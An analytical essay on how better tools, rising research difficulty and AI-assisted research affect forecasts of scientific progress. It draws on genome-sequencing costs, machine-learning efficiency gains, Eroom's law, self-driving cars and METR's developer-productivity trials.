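The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in a reference copy of human DNA by 2005. Halfway through, it looked badly behind. JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government, counted about 80 million bases read in twenty years of work, which left 97.3% of the genome to do. To finish on time, the project would have to double its capacity every 18 months for seven years.

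The standard machine drew dyed fragments of DNA through a slab of gel, which sorted them by length, and a laser identified the bases. It could read 700 or 800 bases in a row. Preparing the gels took skill and a lot of labour, and software then had to fit the pieces together. JASON found that at some centres about half of all the effort went into closing gaps and correcting errors afterwards, with only simple sequence editors to help.

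In October 1998, with about 6% of the sequence complete, the leaders of the Human Genome Project moved its finishing date up two years, to the end of 2003. The US National Human Genome Research Institute called this goal "audacious" in its plan, but the project met it. By November 2002 the sequencing centres could produce more than 1,400 million finished bases a year for under nine cents each, according to the US Department of Energy, which helped run the American effort. In 1997 the best centres were paying 50 cents a base.

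One important change was a new automated sequencer from Applied Biosystems, which used thin capillaries instead of a slab of gel. In *Notes from a Revolution* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), three former directors of DOE's biology programme judged that the work would have taken many more years without it. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest centres, also put new machines first when explaining why the pace rose in 1998. But Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, credited economies of scale in The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, and the three former directors think that competition from a private company, Celera, sped up the work. So some of the fall in cost came from scale, and a good deal of the rise in output came from extra effort.

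People often measure the gain from better tools by comparing the cost of the first human genome with the latest, which overstates it. NHGRI puts the first at between $500 million and $1 billion. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a summary of the institute's later data, gives about $500 for 2022, so the cost fell by a factor of one to two million. But NHGRI also estimated that a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003, using that year's methods. The first had cost ten to twenty times as much, partly because the project did its early work on older machines and partly because it had to map the genome before sequencing it, which nobody has to do again.

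A drop from $50 million to $500 is still a factor of 100,000, but the product has also changed. The project's error rate was below one in 100,000 bases, which is better than a typical genome today. Most laboratories now produce a draft by aligning its pieces to the project's reference sequence, so the first result has become a tool for getting later ones. In one respect customers get more now, because a person's own genome has six billion bases, counting both copies. NHGRI's cost figures also leave out assembly, alignment and most quality control. Even figures from the same period can differ widely. At nine cents a base, the whole sequence would cost $270 million, more than five times NHGRI's estimate for a second genome in 2003.

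Progress was uneven. Between January and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $3 million to $750,000 as laboratories adopted machines that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the cost rose in 2012 for the first time since records began. A forecaster would therefore have measured a very different gain from better tools in 2008 than in 2012.

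### Did critics extrapolate the early pace?

Kurzweil uses the genome project as a standard example of experts assuming a constant rate of progress. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that critics at the start of the project expected it to take "thousands of years" at the speed of the time. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, quotes a different version from him, in which 1% was done after seven years and the critics called the project impossible. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage from his book saying that biochemists in 1990 doubted that fifteen years would be enough.

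His numbers hold up well. JASON's count implies that the total was about 1.3% in the spring of 1997. It roughly doubled from 2.7% in November 1997 to 6% in October 1998. Four more yearly doublings would have brought it to 96% in late 2002, so extending the measured trend would have produced an excellent forecast.

The critics are harder to find. The best candidate is the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the genome would take a hundred years. The three former directors say that many agreed with him, and that he would have been about right if technology had stayed as it was in 1985. If they remember it correctly, this is a clear case of the fixed-tools assumption, but they were writing three decades later about a dispute with the critics. By the formula in the previous section, finishing a hundred years of work in 15 requires the pace to grow by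 about 20% a year, including growth from funding as well as tools.

*Gene Sequencing*, a critic's letter in The Scientist from the period, also comes close to the error of ignoring better tools, because its argument rests on present difficulty. The critic wrote that a leading supporter of the project was underestimating the problems and the time involved. The critic pointed out that biologists had needed considerable effort to sequence a virus with 49,133 bases and still had no full sequence for the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4 million.

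Much of the opposition to sequencing the human genome was compatible with expecting sequencing machines to improve enormously. When biologists first discussed the idea in 1985, its expense and size bothered them most, according to Time's *The Gene Hunt*. Leroy Hood, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, recalled thinking that it had "marginal value to the science community". Others feared for their own grants, or expected to learn little from a sequence that mostly does not code for proteins.

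The project's planners expected tools to improve. The Scientist's *NAS Report* quotes a 1988 report for the National Academy of Sciences that recommended starting with a sustained effort to improve the methods for analysing DNA. In 1997 JASON wrote that most observers thought significant advances in technology would be necessary to meet the 2005 date.

The figure of "thousands of years" may come from simply dividing the length of the genome by the rate of sequencing. Eighty million bases in twenty years is four million a year, and at that rate the whole genome would take 750 years. The pace at the start must have been slower than this average, which would make the estimate longer. At the pace of the six months before JASON's count, the rest would have taken about 37 years. In the documents, one prominent scientist probably made the error and a letter-writer reasoned in a similar way, but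 this does not show that critics generally expected thousands of years.

### Three cases from machine learning

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and then modernised it one step at a time, so the gain from each step is unusually easy to see.

Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. He thought a graphics processor and code written to suit it would likely make training another hundred times faster. His copy of the original network got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong. He then added modern methods without changing the network's size. Changing the measure of error it trained on and the procedure for adjusting its weights reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel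 at random, for variety, reduced them to 43. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped reduce them to 32. Together these methods made training take almost four times as long, so the run would have taken nearly twelve days in 1989. With seven times as many training images, the network made 54 mistakes using the old methods and 24 using the new ones.

Better methods could not fully replace better hardware. After these few changes, Karpathy ran out of ideas that helped a network this small. Several well-known inventions since 1989 are useful mainly in much larger networks, which nobody could have trained then. He wrote that if he were sent back to 1989, he would eventually be stuck without a bigger computer.

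The comparison does not cover labour, because Karpathy did not record his hours and there is no count from 1989. Shared software may well be the largest saving for an individual researcher, however. LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou had written their own software for building networks, while Karpathy could use PyTorch, a free library that thousands of other people maintain and test. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) names software tools alongside hardware as a great influence on progress in the field.

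The second case is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Karpathy estimates that training it cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. In January 2026 his open-source project nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using eight Nvidia chips for three hours. Within a few months the project had cut that to about two hours and $50. Going by the chips' rated speeds and rental prices, a dollar bought roughly 20 times as much computation in January 2026 as in 2019, which leaves a factor of nearly 30 for better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips. Some of the data gain came from pretrained models. Nanochat was trained on web pages selected as educational by a filter, which had itself been trained on the judgements of a far larger language model than anyone had in 2019. These costs exclude salaries and failed experiments.

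The third case is bird recognition. In a cartoon that the webcomic xkcd published in September 2014, a programmer needs a few hours to make an app check whether a user is in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to make it check whether a photo shows a bird. By 2022, beginners taking a free online machine learning course from fast.ai were building a bird recogniser in the first lesson, with code that ran in a few minutes. The code started from a network that other people had already trained on more than a million labelled photographs, and adjusted it with a few hundred more. Most of the saving in effort comes from that pretrained network, because beginners reuse the labelling, training and design that went into it.

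But the cartoon is a poor measure of progress since 2014, because the main tools already existed. In 2012 a neural network had won the leading image-recognition contest, whose thousand categories included dozens of kinds of bird. Within about a month of the cartoon, the photo-sharing site Flickr responded with a web page that did both jobs, using vision software it had been developing for some time. The programmer's five-year estimate was therefore already out of date when the cartoon appeared. A forecaster can make the same mistake just by not knowing which tools are already available.

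For the cases with figures at both dates, the yearly gains are:

| Task | Earlier cost or time | Later cost or time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished base of human DNA | $0.50 (1997) | under $0.09 (2002) | at least 1.4-fold |
| A finished human genome, after the first | $50 million (2003) | $20–25 million (2006) | 1.3-fold |
| A draft human genome | $14 million (2006) | under $1,500 (late 2015) | 2.7-fold |
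| Training the 1989 digit network | 3 days (1989) | 90 seconds (2022) | 1.3-fold |
| Training a model to GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 2.5-fold |

A gain of 1.3-fold a year compounds to about 14-fold over ten years, and a gain of 2.7-fold a year compounds to about 20,000-fold. If a forecaster takes g from a famous case, the result therefore depends mostly on which case they choose.

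### Why saving compute is not saving researchers' time

For AI, some estimates also cover many models at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It found that the requirement halves about every eight months, which is close to a 3-fold gain each year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. An estimate from late 2025 is higher, at about 6-fold a year, but its range runs from 1-fold, which would mean no improvement in methods, to 50-fold.

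The estimates are so uncertain partly because the gain depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing. Karpathy's small digit network had run into the same limit. The same rate of algorithmic progress may therefore not apply to both a student's project and a frontier laboratory.

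Even an exact figure would not be the g that a forecast needs. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for training runs, and better methods cut the computation by a factor of three. By Amdahl's law, the project goes 1.5 times as fast, but only if the team keeps its runs the same size. Frontier laboratories tend to use the saving to train larger models, so a run can take as long as before. The researchers get a better model for their money, which is progress, but they may not save any time.

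Further speedups also become less useful. With one workstation and three-day runs, a researcher in 1989 could train the digit network about 120 times a year, and waiting must have held the work back. At 90 seconds a run, a researcher will spend longer deciding what to try next than waiting for the result. Another tenfold speedup, to nine seconds, would hardly shorten the project.

Making algorithms more efficient also takes research. A method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third may have taken a team a year to find, and the efficiency figure does not include that year. Adding the efficiency gain to a measured trend in what AI models can do would also count the tools twice.

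### Cases that nobody tells

People know these examples because they turned out well, and nobody would use the genome project to illustrate the power of better tools if it had stalled at 6%. JASON's report also describes an idea for reading single DNA molecules one base at a time, which some biologists had hoped to do for at least thirty years. In 1997 this was still a research project, so a cost comparison could not have included it, because there was no completed job to price at either date. In drug discovery, costs rose for decades while the tools improved.

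The choice of starting date matters just as much. According to the bird cartoon's hover text, in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave some undergraduates a summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera, and half a century later people were still working on it. Recognising a bird went from a five-year project in 2014 to a beginner's exercise in under a decade, but after Minsky's summer project, researchers had steadily improving tools for more than forty years before the method that worked well took over.

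A fairer test would start with a list of problems that a field considered open at some date, written before anyone knew which would be solved. Someone would then revisit every problem on it, including those researchers had abandoned. None of the cases here comes from such a list, so their yearly gains are probably well above the average for research problems.

They also measure how hard it is to repeat past research, as does Yudkowsky's five-year estimate. Karpathy already knew which ideas from 33 years of research had worked, and he got most of his improvement from a handful of them. The people who found those ideas also spent time on others that failed, and better tools shorten that search only if they make the failures quicker or rarer.

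The method understates the effect of tools in one respect. A task that was impossible at the earlier date has no C₁, so the formula leaves it out, even if a new instrument helped make it possible.

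## How much harder research becomes as a field advances

Better tools make old results easier to repeat, but a forecast is about results that nobody has yet. Researchers usually solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones may get harder as fast as the tools improve, leaving the pace of research unchanged. This is the best reason not to move a forecast earlier merely because tools will improve.

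### Moore's law and the number of researchers

The best-known evidence comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. They define research productivity as

(growth rate of the technology) / (effective number of researchers).

Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate, such as a 2% rise in crop yields every year. Bloom and colleagues found that the growth rate per researcher was falling almost everywhere they looked.

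Bloom, Jones and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the 2017 working paper that preceded their article, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided each year's total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips improved no faster at the end of that period than at the start, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

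The engineers of 2014 had much better tools than those of 1971, including computers built from chips that earlier engineers had designed. Research budgets cover equipment, so the count of effort includes what companies paid for these tools. Any help the tools gave beyond their cost raised research productivity. The fall of 6.8% a year is therefore the rise in difficulty minus the gain from tools, or h − g in the symbols used earlier. If tools made researchers 5% more effective each year, difficulty must have risen by nearly 12% a year.

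A forecaster who uses the 6.8% for h and then adds a gain from tools counts the tools twice. Suppose a goal is a hundred years away at today's pace, research effort grows by 4% a year and research productivity falls by 6.8% a year. The pace of progress then falls by 2.8% a year, so all future research adds up to only about 36 years of progress at today's pace, and the goal is never reached. If the forecaster adds another 3% a year for tools, the forecast changes from never to 91 years.

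The working paper applies the same method to other fields. The last column here is calculated from the yearly falls.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Effort needed after 20 years to keep the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 3.9 times |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 2.7 times |
| US economy as a whole | 5.1% | 2.8 times |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10% | 7.4 times |

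Nintil, a blog on research and progress, reports that Boeing and Hünermund used the method outside the United States in 2020 and found the same pattern.

The measured fall in research productivity depends heavily on whose research one counts. Weighting each chip company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold fall instead of an 18-fold one. If one counts only Intel's spending, the fall is 347-fold, because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

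Some of the fall may also come from crowding, since duplicated work lowers output per researcher even if the problems get no harder. If doubling the number of researchers produced only 41% more ideas, the 18-fold fall would shrink to about 4-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast. Their 6.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to a field that is hiring slowly.

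### When difficulty rises with progress

In the simple model used earlier, difficulty rises by a fixed percentage every year. Economists more often assume that it rises with the progress a field has made. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the relationship as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the level of the technology and I is research effort. β sets how quickly the work gets harder as A rises, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. Better tools can enter as a larger θ.

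A new tool saves less time if research gets harder as the field advances. Suppose a field is 100 years from its goal, with effort growing by 4% a year, λ equal to 1 and steady progress. A new tool then makes every researcher twice as effective overnight. If difficulty depended only on the calendar, the field would reach its goal in 50 years. But if difficulty rises with progress, researchers meet the harder problems sooner, and the goal takes 83 years. The tool saves only about 17 years because it has the same effect as doubling the workforce, which would have happened anyway in that time.

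Tools that keep improving help more, though still less than the simple model implies. In the earlier example, a gain of 3% a year from tools cut a hundred years to 46. If difficulty rises with progress, the same gain cuts it only to 65.

Erdil and colleagues also tested how well the data support the equation. They estimate λ/β at about 0.25 for the US economy, so research effort has to grow by about 4% a year to sustain productivity growth of 1%. Bloom and colleagues' figure is 0.32. But research effort and productivity both rose so steadily between 1948 and 2014 that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three years of uncorrelated data. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect.

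Hardly anyone believes that. A more likely problem is that the spending in the data is a poor measure of the research that made the economy more productive. Erdil and colleagues extend this criticism to Bloom's other cases, but it seems weaker for chips, because the companies counted are the ones that made chips denser.

### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, research productivity fell while some of the tools improved even faster than computer chips. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and three colleagues, who found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Adjusted for inflation, it had fallen a hundredfold by 2010. They named this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

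In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell contrasts this decline in productivity with the improvement in research tools. Over the same sixty years, companies adopted DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and computer-aided design, and several of these became orders of magnitude cheaper. The US regulator still approved only 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year. By 2010, each new drug cost an average of $2.17 billion in research, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

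*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a reader's summary of the 2012 paper, lists three of the paper's main explanations: new drugs have to improve on existing ones, regulators have become stricter, and companies switched to testing compounds against single molecular targets before they understood the diseases well.

In the later essay, Scannell puts most weight on the first of these. When a patent expires, the drug gets much cheaper but works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A company has little reason to develop an antidepressant slightly better than a cheap generic, so it turns to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

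His other explanation concerns the animal and laboratory tests that companies use to choose which compounds to try in people. Scannell argues that companies gain more from a test whose ranking of compounds better matches their ranking in patients than from testing a hundred times as many. Suppose, for example, that laboratory scores and true effects both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. The top scorer among 100 compounds will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical compound, and the top scorer among 10,000 will be 1.9 better. If the correlation falls to 0.3, the top scorer among 10,000 will be less than 1.2 better, which is slightly worse than the top scorer among 100 at the higher correlation.

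Scannell thinks past successes have made drug discovery harder. Companies found good drugs where laboratory tests predicted well what would work in patients, as with bacterial infections and high blood pressure. Those drugs removed the incentive to look for more, which left researchers with the diseases that have poor tests.

Only part of this applies to forecasts of what will be possible. A cheap generic makes a new drug less profitable but no harder to discover, so someone forecasting the first drug of its kind can ignore that effect. The weak tests matter more, because they show that enormous gains in one step of research can do little to improve the overall result when another step determines it.

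The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Approvals have since roughly doubled, and drugs per dollar have recovered modestly. Scannell credits genetics, which lets companies identify patients whose disease has a single clear cause and build a laboratory test that predicts well for them. Many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients. The recovery is small compared with the hundredfold fall, but a forecaster who extended sixty years of decline would have missed it. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry, which rarely holds a project up.

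### Chollet's case that science advances linearly

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, concluded from this kind of evidence that "modern scientific progress is measurably linear". Yudkowsky quotes the passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, that mathematics moves no faster than in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly on nearly all its measures for decades.

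He gave the longer argument in an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. Computers became a million times faster after 1960, and every discovery gave later researchers better tools. Yet he judged that computer scientists' knowledge was only a few times broader than in 1960. He concluded that making an impact gets exponentially harder, which cancels the exponential growth in people and tools. If he is right, forecasters can assume a constant pace of progress.

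To support his claim that research gets harder as a field advances, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each puts a fixed amount of effort into the discoveries with the most total impact. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline.

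His figures don't decline exponentially. The second score is 39% of the first, but the third is 79% of the second, whereas an exponential decline would have the same ratio each time. The figures come much closer to a square-root rule, in which four researchers achieve twice as much as one. That rule predicts scores of about 332 and 255 for the second and third researchers, and it follows from his assumptions as long as plenty of easy discoveries remain. Until those discoveries start to run out, a workforce that grows exponentially makes exponential progress at half the rate, so his model doesn't produce linear progress. He offered the model without data, although he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in support.

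The larger problem is that the meaning of "linear" depends on how progress is measured. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet discusses measuring progress by how often significant discoveries occur. By that measure, a constant stream of equally significant discoveries is linear progress. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so the same stream gives them exponential growth, and they and Chollet could be describing the same history.

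Erdil and colleagues convert the ratings of Stockfish, a leading chess program, into computing efficiency with a formula in which every doubling of efficiency adds about 99 rating points. If a program's efficiency grows exponentially, doubling every year, its rating therefore rises linearly, by about 99 points a year.

The same objection applies in reverse to Bloom and colleagues. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and finds it unsurprising that the next doubling should take 25 times as many researchers as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher was achieving over a million times more than before. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A better unit would not settle the question for science as a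 whole, because *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together.

A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by sticking to the unit they used to estimate the remaining work. If chips need ten more doublings to reach some goal, the forecast depends on the effort per doubling, not the effort per transistor. An expert who says that AI is "a tenth of the way" to human level hasn't given a unit, so nobody can tell whether, with linear progress, the rest would take nine times as long as the first tenth.

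Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science has progressed linearly. He blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI system to have the same trouble. But he rejected Chollet's more general claim that bottlenecks keep every self-improving system from growing exponentially. He answered that world economic output has grown exponentially because people find ways around the bottlenecks.

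This answers the general claim but not the one about research, because the world's workforce grew too, so its output does not show what a fixed number of researchers could achieve. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed by a factor of nearly two. A steady pace of this kind hides rapid growth in effort, and it can last only while effort or tools keep growing. Chollet himself drew that conclusion in 2012, when he predicted that science would slow as its resources dwindled.

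### Research productivity in machine learning

Estimates of how much harder AI research has become depend mostly on what one counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers misses the growing amount of computing used for experiments, which also drives progress in software. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) therefore treats computing power as a second input alongside people.

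*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives figures that show how much the choice of input matters. Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in computation from better methods, has improved about 3-fold a year for a decade, which is a constant flow of ideas by Bloom's definition. Investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, or more than 9,000-fold over ten years. If hardware spending is the input, research productivity therefore fell more than 9,000-fold. That figure is far too pessimistic, because much of the hardware is used to serve customers, not for research.

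Counting researchers gives a milder result. If efficiency now improves 6-fold a year, as a newer estimate in the report suggests, the flow of ideas has risen by a factor of about 1.6. Research productivity has then fallen if the effective number of researchers grew by more than 60%, which it probably did. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, according to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), and computer science itself was expanding.

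Even choosing which researchers to count is hard. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks. Counting only the people who work on chess programs makes them seem suddenly more productive, although researchers in other fields had done most of the work on neural networks.

Lu and colleagues measured ideas more directly, using 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun in the abstracts as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row, and counted the idea as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The supply of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and again after the transformer in 2017. A decline followed each jump, and the number of ideas in use fell more steeply after the second. The same pattern appeared in structural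 biology after two new tools, a method of imaging molecules with electron microscopes and the AI system AlphaFold.

Lu and colleagues think that researchers concentrate on whatever has just worked and neglect the variety that the next breakthrough will need. They may be right, but their count measures vocabulary, and a field can become much more capable while using fewer new nouns. They also say that the data since 2022 are too limited for a firm conclusion about language models.

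Other evidence suggests that crowding and rising difficulty both play a part. *Position* (2024), a paper on negative results in machine learning, argues that researchers waste computing on ideas others have already tried, because failures rarely get published. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a forum post, uses team sizes and citation counts to argue that AI researchers must master more and more before they can contribute. The two problems call for different corrections to a forecast. Sharing failures could reduce duplication quickly, but researchers would still have a growing amount to learn.

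Falling research productivity is compatible with the fast growth in METR's time horizons, because companies have raised spending so steeply. It still affects how far a forecaster can safely extend the trend, which reflects rising difficulty and growing spending as well as gains from tools. If spending growth falls below 2.5-fold a year, the trend should slow unless better tools make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in computing will bring exponential or only linear growth in what AI can do.

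### Self-driving cars

Sometimes the remaining work was larger than anyone knew. In 2007 several driverless cars completed the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and companies then invested billions of dollars. Sixteen years later, Second Thoughts' essay *The AI Progress Paradox* reported that cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody behind the wheel, but that self-driving cars were still not ready for general use.

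The essay attributes the difficulty to the number of unusual situations that self-driving cars encounter. Pranksters disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Cars drove into fire scenes, and one Cruise car entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Developers could not list such problems in advance because a car has to handle ordinary roads before it can drive enough miles to encounter them.

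This takes so long because problems get harder to find as failures become rarer. If a car fails once in 10,000 miles, its developers find a new problem every 10,000 miles. Once it fails only once in 100,000 miles, finding each new problem takes ten times as much driving. If that improvement takes three years, the fleet must grow tenfold in the same period just to keep finding problems at the same rate. Faster computers and better simulators help engineers fix known problems, but they help less with finding problems nobody has imagined.

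The delay has since ended in some places. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and by 2025 it was also selling rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, though General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Choosing a city, mapping it and learning its oddities is a much smaller job than building a car that can drive anywhere a person can. Forecasters of "driverless taxis in one city" and "no more need for human drivers" would therefore have needed very different dates, even if they agreed about tools.

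Second Thoughts predicts that AGI will follow the same course, with each success revealing more of the task, and so puts it decades away. The essay acknowledges that the remaining work can also turn out smaller than it looked, since computers mastered chess and passed a biology exam without the general intelligence people had assumed those tasks required. A forecaster in 2007 who allowed for better sensors and faster computers would have moved the date for self-driving cars earlier, but the bigger mistake was underestimating how much work was left.

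## How to account for AI speeding up AI research

AI models can be used as tools for AI research. If each new model helps its developers build the next one sooner, the gain from better tools grows as the field advances, and a forecaster who treats that gain as constant may predict advances later than they happen. The size of the error depends on how much AI speeds up research now and how fast that speed-up is growing.

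### METR's developer trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR in early 2025 with 16 programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on those projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. In most cases a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on the task. When they could, they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

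The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it raised their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can inflate both without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having the developers define each task before the coin flip. The slowdown they found is out of date. It also may not apply to other settings, because these developers knew their projects well and the projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The gap of 39 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened still matters for forecasting, because much of the later evidence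 comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. The original developers' 18% saving is an uplift of 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

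By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to the no-AI group. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent re-analysis, tried to allow for this by choosing values that favour large gains, and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%, which is still modest but applies only to the tools of late 2025.

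The only evidence for early 2026 is a survey. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project, which is a large gain in speed and a small one in value. One of the value questions was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3-fold for speed and between 1.4-fold and 2-fold for value, depending on the question's wording.

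On one value question, the median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown in the same period as the 2025 figure, although in a different group of people. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Enthusiasts may also be over-represented, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

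### What the laboratories report

Public evidence from inside the AI companies is more relevant, but most of it measures how much they use AI rather than how fast their research moves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company notes in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings for this index.

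The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and approves 80 from an AI, the AI's share is 80% and her output hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and approves 400 from the AI, the share is also 80%, but her output is five times as large.

The 26% is easier to convert into a speedup if we assume that work would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time. Handing it to AI then lets them do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. Any help AI gives with the other 74% would increase this further.

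Anthropic's staff put their own uplift much higher, at about 4-fold, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report published with the model). Cunningham and colleagues call this figure very likely an overestimate. According to METR, it comes from a poll of 130 people on the company's messaging service. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and estimate how long those would take by hand. This would inflate the uplift, because even an unnecessary dashboard would count for all the time it would have taken to build without AI.

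OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and either way it measures computing used, not research progress. Researchers presumably would not use so much computing if it didn't help. But by the company's own figures, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks, and its GPT-6 model fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

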